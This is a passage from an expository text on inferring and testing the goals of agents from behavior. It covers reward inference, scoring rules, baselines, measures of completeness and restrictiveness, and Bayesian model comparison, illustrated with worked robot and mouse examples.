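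They also simulated inference about a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. One model assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she did the task, that probability returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now explained the whole sequence as noise. Another model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people weigh immediate effort so heavily that they keep postponing things they care about. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

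A good prediction record can hide a mistake about an agent's goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boring work is right 99 percent of the time. Using a log score may not fix this. Suppose that theory gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, while a forecaster who knows the goal but understands the plan imperfectly gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 every day. Over the hundred days, the wrong theory gets the better total log score, −5.6 against the forecaster's −10.5. On day 100 alone, the forecaster does better, with −0.1 against −4.6.

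Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to predictions that are closely tied to the reward, like the one for day 100. They aren't convinced by the objection that a forecaster who really understood the goal would also predict the details of the 99 days better. For a long time, models that treated language as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think the structure was there.

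### Better prediction and worse inference

The reward implied by the planner that best predicts behavior isn't always reliable. Milli and Dragan (2019) found a counterexample in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, using data from sixty people who moved through small grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or lost them 2 points, which gives eight possible rewards. In one condition, people were asked only to score points. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch them and try to work out which colors were safe, and because of this, many went out of their way to walk on safe tiles.

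Milli and Dragan then had a simulated robot infer the reward from each person's path. A planner that allowed for teaching predicted the teachers' moves better than one that assumed they only wanted points. But the robot identified the reward slightly less often with the teaching planner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The teaching planner also did worse when people were not teaching. A mixture of the two planners predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone but didn't improve the robot's inferences.

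They explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, retold here with mice. Nine mice each take one of three paths:

| | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice that want cheese | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mice that want water | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Planner A predicts that water-seekers take the middle path a third of the time and the right path otherwise. Planner B reverses those proportions. Both correctly predict that cheese-seekers take the middle path a third of the time and the left path otherwise. The data are four times as probable under A as under B. But the left and right paths reveal the goal under either planner, so only the three mice on the middle path are hard to classify. Starting from even odds, A assigns each of them a probability of one half of wanting water, and B assigns two thirds. B infers their goals better despite predicting behavior worse, since the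 joint probability of their true goals is 0.148 under B and 0.125 under A.

This example depends on assuming even odds. Twice as many of these mice wanted water, and B's error happens to compensate for the wrong assumption. With the correct odds of two to one, A gives the true goals a probability of 0.148 and B only 0.128. If a planner and its prior were both exactly right, no other combination would do better on average. But real planners and priors are both wrong to some degree, and their errors can offset each other, so the investigator should check whether the inferred reward changes much under other planners that predict almost as well.

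### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An investigator could know both the reward and the planner and still be unable to predict the agent in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the system acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and that it always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the system is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the investigator observed it. The investigator sees the decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the model.

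Many models can fit the data from the observed environment and still disagree about a new one. Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* in the new environment if at least one decision is worse than some alternative under every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if ruling out all such decisions leaves only one.

The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between an old and a new treatment. Forty percent of patients naturally have a certain blood pressure level. All of those patients recover with the new treatment, and half recover with the old one. Among all patients, 60 percent recover with the new treatment and 40 percent with the old. The system wants patients to recover, so it chooses the new treatment. Now suppose it treats patients who also take a drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

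The data show what happens to the 40 percent of patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 percent when a drug gives them that blood pressure, so the system might believe that all of them recover or that none do. With the new treatment, all of the 40 percent recover, so the system could expect anything from 40 to 100 percent of patients to recover. With the old one, only half of the 40 percent recover, so the range is 20 to 80 percent.

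Theorem 1 in the paper compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. When the investigator knows nothing else about the patient, the system is weakly predictable exactly when some pair of decisions d and d* satisfies

P(recovery, z | d) − [P(recovery, z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)] > 0

The variable z is the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the probabilities come from the original environment. The left side is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 when the new treatment is compared with the old, and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 when the old is compared with the new. Neither is positive, so the investigator can't exclude either treatment. Bellot and colleagues confirm this by constructing two models that fit all the data. In one, the new treatment cures 80 percent of the patients on the drug and the old one cures 20 percent. In the other, the new treatment cures 40 percent and the old one cures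 80 percent.

More relevant data would narrow the range. If the recovery rates at that blood pressure stayed the same but more than two thirds of the original patients had it naturally, the investigator could rule out the old treatment. Observing a system grounded in several environments also narrows the range, as does causal knowledge that the system shares. For example, if no hidden trait affected both blood pressure and recovery, the rates among patients who reached that level naturally would apply to everyone on the drug, and the system would choose the new treatment.

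Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs about the original environment can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the two bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The system might instead have learned to pursue a proxy that merely accompanies recovery. If the proxy is present in at least 90 percent of recoveries, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the investigator doesn't know how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds are −1 and they can learn nothing from the behavior. The same is true if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

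These limits apply to what can be predicted with certainty, since they count every model that fits, however odd. A forecaster with reason to think some models are more probable than others can still average over the models and give each treatment a probability, but that forecast depends on the forecaster's prior about the system's beliefs.

### Choosing the next situation

Once several hypotheses have survived, the investigator should look for a feasible situation where their forecasts differ most. Each hypothesis needs to be complete, with a reward, a planner and a set of beliefs, so that it gives a probability for every action. A standard measure of disagreement is the expected information from one observation:

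I = H(Σ wᵢpᵢ) − Σ wᵢH(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the forecast from hypothesis i, wᵢ is that hypothesis's current probability, and H is entropy. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts from the uncertainty of the average forecast. The result is zero when all the forecasts agree, even if they are all uncertain. For two equally probable hypotheses, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

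The table applies it to the two rewards from the junction, with a beta of 10 and equal starting probabilities. The agent can turn around in either corridor unless a one-way door prevents it.

| Change at the junction | Probability of choosing left: water reward | Probability of choosing left: turn reward | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right corridor lengthened to eight steps | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
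| Left corridor blocked by a wall | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Left corridor lengthened to eight steps | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Left corridor a dead end behind a one-way door | under 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Lengthening the right corridor is useless, because an agent that enters it by mistake can come back and still reach the water in four steps. The wall is better, but a thirsty agent loses only one step by pushing at it, so it would often push anyway. The one-way door gives the most information, because an agent that takes a wrong turn there loses all the water. The agent has to know about the door beforehand, or the run will mostly test its beliefs.

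Amin and Singh tried a similar strategy on simulated agents in a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their method kept track of all the rewards that fitted the behavior so far. It then chose the maze that would eliminate the most of them even if the agent's behavior there was as uninformative as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's inferred reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error was more than 5. Because these agents never made mistakes, one move could rule out a reward completely. If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, the investigator has to repeat each situation and update the probabilities gradually.

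The calculation can also show that no test would distinguish two hypotheses. For the mouse that likes cheese and its mirror image, the expected information is zero in every situation, so the investigator can treat them as one hypothesis when forecasting. If it is zero only in the situations that can be arranged, the investigator should keep the hypotheses separate and note which untried situation would tell them apart. If the agent does something very improbable under every hypothesis, which posterior predictive checks can detect, the investigator probably needs a new hypothesis.

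## Scoring the forecasts and choosing what to compare them with

A robot enters a series of rooms, each with a charger on the left or right. In the training rooms the charger was always on the right, and the robot turned right 90 percent of the time. This behavior could mean that the robot seeks the charger or that it has a habit of turning right. Before watching the robot in 100 new rooms, an investigator fixes a forecast for each attribution. The first gives a probability of 0.9 that the robot will turn toward the charger, and the second gives a probability of 0.9 that it will turn right.

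| New rooms | Robot turned right | Robot turned left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with the charger on the right | 45 | 5 |
| 50 with the charger on the left | 25 | 25 |

The two forecasts disagree in every room with the charger on the left. The robot took the action each one favored in half of those rooms, so each forecast favored the robot's action in 70 of the 100 rooms overall. The next table compares them with a coin flip and with two adjusted forecasts. Accuracy is the share of actions the forecast favored, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecast gave to the action taken. Lower scores are better.

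| Forecast | Accuracy | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| Seeks the charger, at 0.9 | 70% | −0.765 | 0.25 |
| Turns right, at 0.9 | 70% | −0.765 | 0.25 |
| Either of these, at 0.7 | 70% | −0.611 | 0.21 |
| Both tendencies | 70% | −0.509 | 0.17 |

The last forecast assumes a Boltzmann policy with a beta of 1, a reward of 1.1 for reaching the charger, and another 1.1 for turning right. When the charger is on the right, the rewards add up and the robot turns right 90 percent of the time. When it is on the left, they cancel and the robot is equally likely to turn left or right.

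The two adjusted forecasts have an advantage because their numbers come from the same 100 rooms they are scored on. A fair test would keep the 0.7 and the two rewards fixed and score the forecasts on new rooms.

### Why some scores reward honest probabilities

Both original forecasts give the correct action the higher probability 70 percent of the time, but they still do worse than a coin flip on the log score because they are overconfident. A forecast of 0.9 loses 2.30 whenever the robot takes the other action, which happened in 30 rooms instead of the expected 10. Lowering the probability to 0.7 improves the score by 0.154 per room without changing the attributed goal.

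Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that the robot will go to the charger with probability q, but reports p. The expected log score is

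q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

If an action has probability q and the forecast gives it probability p, the expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the score is highest at p = q. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q) and it is lowest at p = q, so both rules are strictly proper.

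Averaging the probabilities that the forecast gave to the actions taken would instead reward overconfidence. The expected score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), a straight line in p, so a forecaster who thinks the charger even slightly more likely than not does best by reporting certainty. In the new rooms, the robot went to the charger exactly 70 percent of the time, yet the charger forecast scores 0.66 at p = 0.9 and only 0.58 at p = 0.7.

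Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). Reporting an honest probability maximizes expected accuracy, but so does reporting any other probability on the same side of one half. Accuracy is therefore useless for choosing beta. All four forecasts above score 70 percent, including the one that gets both kinds of room right.

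### Choosing between the log and Brier scores

With only two actions, the log and Brier scores both depend only on the probability of the action taken. With three or more, the Brier score also depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability among the other actions. Suppose the robot can also go straight on, and it turns right. One forecast gives 0.6 to right and 0.4 to left, and another gives 0.6 to right and 0.2 to each of the others. Both have a log score of ln 0.6. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three actions, which gives 0.32 for the first forecast and 0.24 for the second. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that any proper score based only on the probability of what happened is equivalent to the log score.

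Rare actions affect the log score much more than the Brier score, because the log score is minus infinity if a forecast gave zero probability to something that happened. In a comparison of daily solar flare forecasts by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite penalty on the log score. Dimitriadis and colleagues also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable that the log score implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously".

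Selten's objection has some merit here. When a forecast gives an action a probability near zero, that number usually comes from the planner rather than the attributed goal, so a single mistake by the robot could give a good attribution a very bad score. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes an action with a probability of 0.01 from one with 0.0001, even though a rare action can be the one that reveals a goal.

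The choice of score can change the result. The charger forecast at 0.9 does worse than a coin flip on the log score but ties with it on the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the investigator should choose the score before seeing the held-out behavior. Another check doesn't depend on this choice. When there are two possible outcomes, every proper score is a weighted average of elementary scores, each of which only registers whether the forecast was above or below some threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the average elementary score at each threshold. A forecast that does better at every threshold does better on every proper score.

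### Scoring whole paths

Researchers who predict movement often score positions instead of actions. *AeroCast* (2026), which predicts the paths of flying obstacles, defines the usual measures. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole path, and final displacement error is that distance at the end of the path.

Suppose the left and right sides of the room are each 3 meters from the middle. In the rooms with the charger on the left, a forecast that the robot will end up at the charger is right half the time and 6 meters off the other half, so its average error is 3 meters. A forecast that the robot will stop in the middle, where it never goes, is always 3 meters off and so has the same average error. If the investigator squares the distances, the middle forecast has the lower average, 9 against 18. *Shifts* (2021), a collection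 of benchmarks that includes predicting how vehicles move, gives a similar example. At a T-junction where drivers turn either way, the path with the least error goes straight on.

A popular remedy is to draw several paths from the forecast and count only the error of the closest. AeroCast draws five. A forecast then scores well if any of its guesses is close to the actual path, which also rewards guessing widely. In the rooms with the charger on the right, the robot turned right 90 percent of the time. Five draws from a correct forecast of 0.9 have an expected best error of 0.35 meters, because when the robot goes left, all five draws often miss it. Five draws from a coin flip score better, with an expected best error of 0.19 meters, even though a coin flip contains no information about the robot.

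A better choice is the *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as a generalization of an older score for single numbers. The energy score is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the actual position, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Lower is better. In the rooms with the charger on the left, an even split between the two sides scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, while stopping in the middle scores 3, so the even split, which is the honest forecast, wins. *MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of animal movement, uses the energy score because it needs only samples from a forecast. The log score needs an explicit probability for each position, which some methods can't supply.

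Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, object to all such measures because two forecasts with the same score can have very different consequences for a self-driving car that relies on them. They propose giving more weight to errors that would change the car's plan. That makes sense for building a car, but an investigator testing what a pedestrian wants shouldn't weight errors by how they would affect a nearby car's plan.

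If the target system's actions are recorded, scoring the actions is usually best. The log score of a path is then the sum of the log scores of its steps. Most of those steps may involve no real choice, as when an agent takes twenty steps down a corridor before one turn, so the investigator should also report the score for only the steps that do involve one.

### What the forecast has to beat

A log score of −0.611 means little until the investigator compares it with something. The easiest comparison to beat is chance, which gives equal probability to every available action and is also the starting point for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Beating chance rules out very little, since the charger forecast and the habit forecast both do so at 0.7.

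Another simple rival is to predict that the system will repeat its last action. If the new rooms come in random order, the robot repeats its previous turn about 58 percent of the time, and a forecast that gives repetition that probability scores −0.680. This rival is weak here, but it can be hard to beat when behavior changes gradually. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that assuming people would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction could outperform the best neural networks of the time. Kay and colleagues found that deep learning didn't consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the movements of 110 animal species. A goal that predicts where a deer will be in five minutes may therefore score well only because deer tend to keep moving the way they were already moving.

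A habit such as turning right is a more specific rival, because it can explain the behavior that suggested the goal. The investigator should also include at least one rival goal. If every room has a window on the right, "wants to reach the window" makes the same predictions as the habit, and only rooms with the window elsewhere would distinguish the two. Short programs can also serve as rivals.

The investigator needs to train every rival forecast on the same data and allow the same adjustments to its confidence. If the investigator lowered the charger forecast to 0.7 but left the habit forecast at 0.9, the charger forecast would appear to score better by 0.154 per room, even though the two score the same when both are set to 0.7.

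All the forecasts should also be scored on the same situations. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations are. The recalibrated charger forecast might score −0.4 for another robot simply because that robot is more consistent.

### How much of the gap a goal closes

No forecast can be perfect if the system is partly random. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of predicting whether something will go up or down. An accuracy of 55 percent would be a striking success for stock prices and a miserable failure for the motion of planets. They propose measuring a theory's *completeness*, the share it achieves of the improvement that is possible over a naive forecast:

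completeness = (theory − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

For the robot, the baseline is the coin flip, which scores −0.693. The ceiling is −0.509, the score of the forecast with both tendencies, because that forecast matches how often the robot turned right in each kind of room. The charger goal at 0.7 and the habit therefore each have a completeness of 0.082/0.184, or 0.45.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling by scoring a lookup table on held-out data. By this measure, cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95 percent complete. The best model they tried for the mistakes people make when imitating a random sequence was 24 percent complete. The lookup table works only with many observations of each situation. When there are too few, a more flexible learner, such as a neural network, can supply the benchmark, but it might improve with more data, so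 the true ceiling could be higher than its score.

If the target system is a program, the investigator can sometimes measure its randomness directly by resetting it to the same state and running it many times. If it does the same thing each time, the best possible log score for a forecaster who knows the full state is 0.

The ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that, in the rooms with the charger on the left, the robot went to the charger whenever its battery was low and never otherwise. A forecaster who could read the battery would predict those fifty turns perfectly, which would raise the ceiling to −0.163 and lower the completeness of the same charger forecast from 0.45 to 0.16. Low completeness can therefore be a reason to refine the goal, for example to "seeks the charger when its battery is low", while completeness near 1 suggests that any further improvement has to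 come from new measurements.

Completeness also depends on the mix of situations. If only 10 of the 100 rooms had the charger on the left and the robot kept the same tendencies, the charger goal would be 87 percent complete, because charger-seeking and habit would agree in most of the rooms. An investigator could therefore make almost any goal look complete by choosing rooms where the goal and habit agree.

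Completeness has the same form as the *skill scores* that meteorologists use. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. In at least one common case, the advantage from misreporting disappears as the number of forecasts grows, but it is still safer to rank the forecasts by their plain scores and use completeness only to describe how close the best one comes to the best achievable score.

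### Theories that permit almost anything

An attribution can also get a high score by being so flexible that it would fit any robot. In an extreme case given by Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. When the charger is on the right, the robot's reward is ln 0.9 for turning right and ln 0.1 for turning left. When the charger is on the left, the reward is ln 0.5 for either turn. This reward scores −0.509 in the 100 rooms, the same as the forecast with both tendencies.

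In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, Selten (1989) scores theories that predict the outcome will fall within a given set. The score is r − a, where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall in the set, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the set contains. Subtracting the area penalizes a theory for allowing more outcomes. "The robot goes to the charger" allows one of two turns and is right 70 percent of the time, so it scores 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. "The robot goes left or right" is always right but allows both turns, so it scores 1 − 1, or 0.

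Others have used the ratio r/a, which can favor very narrow theories. In a room with ten exits, suppose one theory names a single exit and is right 20 percent of the time, while another names five and is right 90 percent of the time. The ratio is 2 for the first theory and 1.8 for the second. Selten's measure, the difference r − a, is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Selten also proved that essentially only the difference meets a short list of plausible requirements.

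The area is less helpful for theories with adjustable numbers. Any robot here can be described by two frequencies, how often it turns right when the charger is on the right and how often it does so when the charger is on the left, so all possible robots form a square. The charger goal with an adjustable confidence covers only a line across that square, which has no area. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that, under Selten's measure, every such theory counts as maximally restrictive, however much behavior it can approximate. A line that wound back and forth across the whole square would come close to every possible robot and still have an area of zero.

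Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how closely a theory can fit random hypothetical behavior. They generate examples of such behavior, fit the theory to each as well as possible, and divide the remaining error by the error of a naive forecast. The average of this ratio across the generated examples is the theory's *restrictiveness*. It is 0 for a theory that can fit anything and close to 1 for a theory that usually does no better than the naive forecast.

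To do the calculation for the robot, suppose every pair of frequencies is equally likely, the naive forecast is a coin flip, and the error is the squared difference between predicted and actual frequencies.

| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Restrictiveness | Best log score in the 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the charger | 1 | 0.75 | −0.611 |
| Seeks the charger and likes turning right | 2 | 0.50 | −0.509 |
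| Any reward for any turn in any room | 2 | 0 | −0.509 |

The last two theories fit equally well, but the theory with two tendencies excludes robots that avoid the charger or prefer turning left, so its success is more informative. Counting adjustable parameters would not reveal this difference, because both theories have the same number.

Fudenberg and colleagues found something similar in real theories. A version of cumulative prospect theory with only three parameters could fit most random valuations of gambles quite well, so its high completeness is less impressive than it looks. But a model can fit well without being so flexible. One model of the first moves people make in unfamiliar games assumes that players respond noisily to an opponent who chooses at random. It fitted real choices better than a well-known rival and was also more restrictive. The result depends on which hypothetical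 behavior counts as possible, so it is worth repeating the calculation with different assumptions.

Both measures still use the parameters that best fit the data being predicted. Einsiedler instead draws the parameters from a distribution fixed in advance, based on earlier studies, and scores the resulting predictions. Cumulative prospect theory kept 66 percent of its fitted completeness and expected utility theory 85 percent, but a third theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3 percent. In the robot example, the charger goal has a completeness of 0.45 when the investigator fits its confidence to the new rooms, but −0.39 when the investigator uses the 0.9 from the training rooms.

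### Putting an error bar on the difference

The charger forecast at 0.9 did 0.071 worse per room than a coin flip, but it might have done better in another 100 rooms. *Bootstrapping* estimates how much the difference would vary:

1. For each run, subtract one forecast's log score from the other's.
2. Draw runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
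3. Compute the average difference per decision in this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

If each room is a separate run, and each new set has fifty rooms of each kind as the original did, the range is about −0.25 to 0.11. Because this range includes zero, the investigator can't conclude that the charger forecast is worse than chance. If the robot kept the same tendencies, the investigator would need about 620 rooms for the range to exclude zero.

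The investigator has to subtract one forecast's score from the other's in each room before resampling, because the forecasts cover the same rooms and their errors are related. The difference between the charger and habit forecasts is exactly zero, with a range of −0.30 to 0.30. Treating their scores as independent would give a range of only −0.25 to 0.25, because in the rooms with the charger on the left, whenever one forecast fails, the other succeeds.

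If a run covers several rooms, the investigator has to keep them together when resampling, just as when setting aside held-out data. With only ten runs, the range would be unreliable and probably too narrow. Waghmare and Ziegel list several formal tests for comparing two forecasters, some of which suit a single long sequence that can't be divided into runs.

An error bar of this kind doesn't correct for fitting. The forecast with both tendencies beats the recalibrated charger forecast by 0.102, with a range of 0.02 to 0.18, but both use numbers fitted to these rooms, two in the first forecast and one in the second.

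### When an imitator predicts better

Suppose the investigator uses half of the new rooms to train an imitator, a model that learns from recorded situations and actions without using a reward. The imitator would learn that the robot turns right about 90 percent of the time when the charger is on the right and half the time when it is on the left. In the other half of the rooms, the imitator would score about −0.51, much better than the charger goal's −0.611.

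This shows that the charger goal leaves something out, but the robot may still seek the charger. It is more useful to test whether the goal improves a forecast that already includes the habit. Adding the charger to the recalibrated habit raises the score from −0.611 to −0.509, so the charger's location helps predict what the robot will do, even though the charger goal alone doesn't beat the habit alone. Tests in more rooms would have to confirm the improvement, because the comparison uses fitted numbers.

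The imitator's training also included rooms with the charger on the left, information that the original forecasts lacked. An imitator trained only in the original rooms would have had no basis for predicting those turns. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the usual expectation in economics that theories predict less well than flexible learners but are more restrictive and carry over better to new settings. If that holds here, a goal should predict less accurately than an imitator in familiar conditions and more accurately in some unfamiliar ones. An investigator can test this by freezing both and moving the charger to a position that was not used in developing either, such as behind the robot.

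If the imitator predicts better there too, the case for the goal is much weaker. A goal that adds nothing to the imitator's forecast in any condition gives us no new predictive power, like the desires of Dennett's lectern, though it may still be useful as a short summary. But the imitator's success isn't evidence that the robot has no goal, because a large enough network could predict the robot by learning to work out routes to the charger. Its predictions would then depend on the goal even though the investigator had left the reward out of its design.

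Sometimes a forecast leaves out a belief. Suppose the robot always wants the charger but notices it only half the time when it is on the left, and turns right when it sees no charger. If it follows each of these rules 90 percent of the time, it will go left in exactly half of the rooms where the charger is on the left, as the real robot did. This forecast scores −0.509, the same as the one in which the robot likes turning right for its own sake. A beeping charger would distinguish the two explanations. A robot that had failed to notice the charger should now go left about 90 percent of the time, while a robot that likes turning right should still go left only half the time.

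## Bayesian comparison and checks of whether the best model fits

In the robot's 100 new rooms, two attributions tied for the best log score. Under one, the robot seeks the charger and also likes turning right. The other allows each turn to have any reward in each kind of room. An investigator might choose the attribution that is more probable given the data, or the one that would better predict the robot's behavior in another room like these. These criteria can favor different attributions, and neither shows whether the chosen one describes the robot well, because it may only be the best of several bad ones.

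### Which attribution is most probable

The *marginal likelihood* of an attribution M is the probability that it gives to the data D before any fitting:

P(D | M) = Σ P(R | M) Π π(a | s, R)

Each R is one specific version of the attribution, such as a charger worth 1.1. P(R | M) is the prior probability of that version, and the product is over the recorded actions. If the versions vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the attribution itself:

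P(M | D) = P(M) P(D | M) / Σ P(M′) P(D | M′)

The prior for the charger goal makes every probability of going to the charger between 0.5 and 1 equally likely. The best value, 0.7, gives the 100 recorded turns a log probability of −61.1. Averaging the probability of those turns over the whole range lowers the log probability to −62.6, because every other value fits worse. The table's figures for the other attributions are calculated in the same way, and all five attributions have the same prior probability.

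| Attribution | Log marginal likelihood | Posterior probability | Leave-one-out score per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −69.3 | under 0.001 | −0.693 |
| Seeks the charger | −62.6 | under 0.001 | −0.621 |
| Turns right | −62.6 | under 0.001 | −0.621 |
| Both tendencies | −53.5 | 0.80 | −0.529 |
| Any reward for any turn | −54.9 | 0.20 | −0.529 |

The attribution with both tendencies is four times as probable as the one that allows any reward. It permits only a quarter of all possible pairs of frequencies, so its prior is four times as dense around the frequencies that the robot showed.

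*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) approximates this penalty for flexibility. The marginal likelihood is roughly the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model, times the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's. An elaborate goal has more adjustable parameters, and each one that the data narrow reduces the marginal likelihood further. The elaborate goal scores higher than a simpler one only if its better fit outweighs these reductions. One of the paper's examples is Mercury's orbit. General relativity could not have explained most other orbits, so it has a higher marginal likelihood than rival explanations that could have been adjusted to fit many.

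The penalty depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the investigator describes the robot by its rewards instead of its frequencies, and treats every reward from 0 to 10 as equally likely, both for the charger and for turning right. The data then favor both tendencies over the charger alone by about 2,000 to 1. With a range of 0 to 100,000, they favor the charger alone by about 5 to 1. The forecasts for the next room are nearly the same with either range, because 100 rooms are enough to show that both rewards are close to 1.

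### Which attribution predicts new data best

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* removes one observation, fits the attribution to the rest, and scores its forecast for the missing one. It does this for every observation in turn and averages the results:

LOO = (1/n) Σ log P(Dᵢ | D₋ᵢ, M)

Here Dᵢ is the observation left out and D₋ᵢ is the rest. If the investigator leaves out a room where the robot went to the charger, the fitted charger goal gives that turn a probability of 70/101, or 0.693. For a room where it went the other way, the probability is 30/101, or 0.297. The average logarithm of these probabilities over the 70 rooms of the first kind and 30 of the second is −0.621.

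By this measure, the attribution with both tendencies ties with the one that allows any reward. Once the investigator has fitted both to 99 rooms, their forecasts are almost identical, so it no longer matters that the second could have described many other robots.

Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible number of observations left out. The terms range from predicting a single observation from all the others to predicting every observation from the prior alone. A tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the data. If the prior allows rewards up to 100,000, these predictions are very poor, because nearly every reward in that range implies a robot that never errs.

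Fong and Holmes demonstrated the effect with 100 points scattered around a sloping line. With a moderate prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood was correctly higher for a straight line than for a constant. With a very wide prior, it was higher for the constant, with a log marginal likelihood of −158.8 against −160.8 for the line. When they trained the models on a tenth of the data before starting to score them, the line scored higher under every prior they tried.

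Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the marginal likelihood measures how likely the prior was to generate these data. It can favor one model even when another would predict better after learning from the same data. For a prediction test, the score after learning is usually the one that matters. The marginal likelihood is more useful when the prior reflects real information, for example if the investigator has already measured the rewards of fifty similar robots. Leave-one-out can be too lenient toward needlessly complex models. Fong and Holmes cite a proof that, in choosing among linear models, it can fail to settle on the right one no matter how much data there is.

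Refitting a model once for every observation can take a long time. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe a shortcut that fits the model once, draws S samples from the posterior, and estimates

P(Dᵢ | D₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [(1/S) Σ 1/P(Dᵢ | Rₛ)]

A few samples that make Dᵢ very improbable can dominate this average. Their method smooths the largest terms and computes k̂, which measures how extreme those terms are. When k̂ exceeds 0.7, they recommend refitting without that observation or using a more robust model.

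For behavioral data, the investigator should usually leave out whole runs. Removing a run changes the posterior more than removing a step, and Vehtari and Bockting (2026) note in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* that the shortcut often fails for such groups. They also show that refitting, the usual gold standard, can go wrong, and they provide an error estimate that flags the cases where it does.

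### Agents and Devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use marginal likelihoods to ask whether a system is better described as pursuing some goal or as reacting mechanically to its inputs. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done to its next action. An *agent* is a planner with a goal. Each category is a mixture, which averages the probability of the behavior over all the devices or all the agents. With a prior probability of 1/2 for each category, the posterior probability that the system is an agent is

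P(agent | D) = M_g(D) / (M_g(D) + M_d(D))

where M_g(D) and M_d(D) are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures give to the actions.

In general, the mixtures could include every computable device and every computable goal, with more weight on those with short descriptions. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. This gives 24 possible contexts, each with its own unknown action probabilities. An agent wants one of the four balloons and follows an epsilon-greedy policy with an unknown error rate. They then moved a triangle around the grid and calculated the probabilities.

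| Path | Log probability, devices | Log probability, agents | Posterior for "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 | 0.00 |
| Straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 | 1.00 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | −83.5 | −72.0 | 1.00 |
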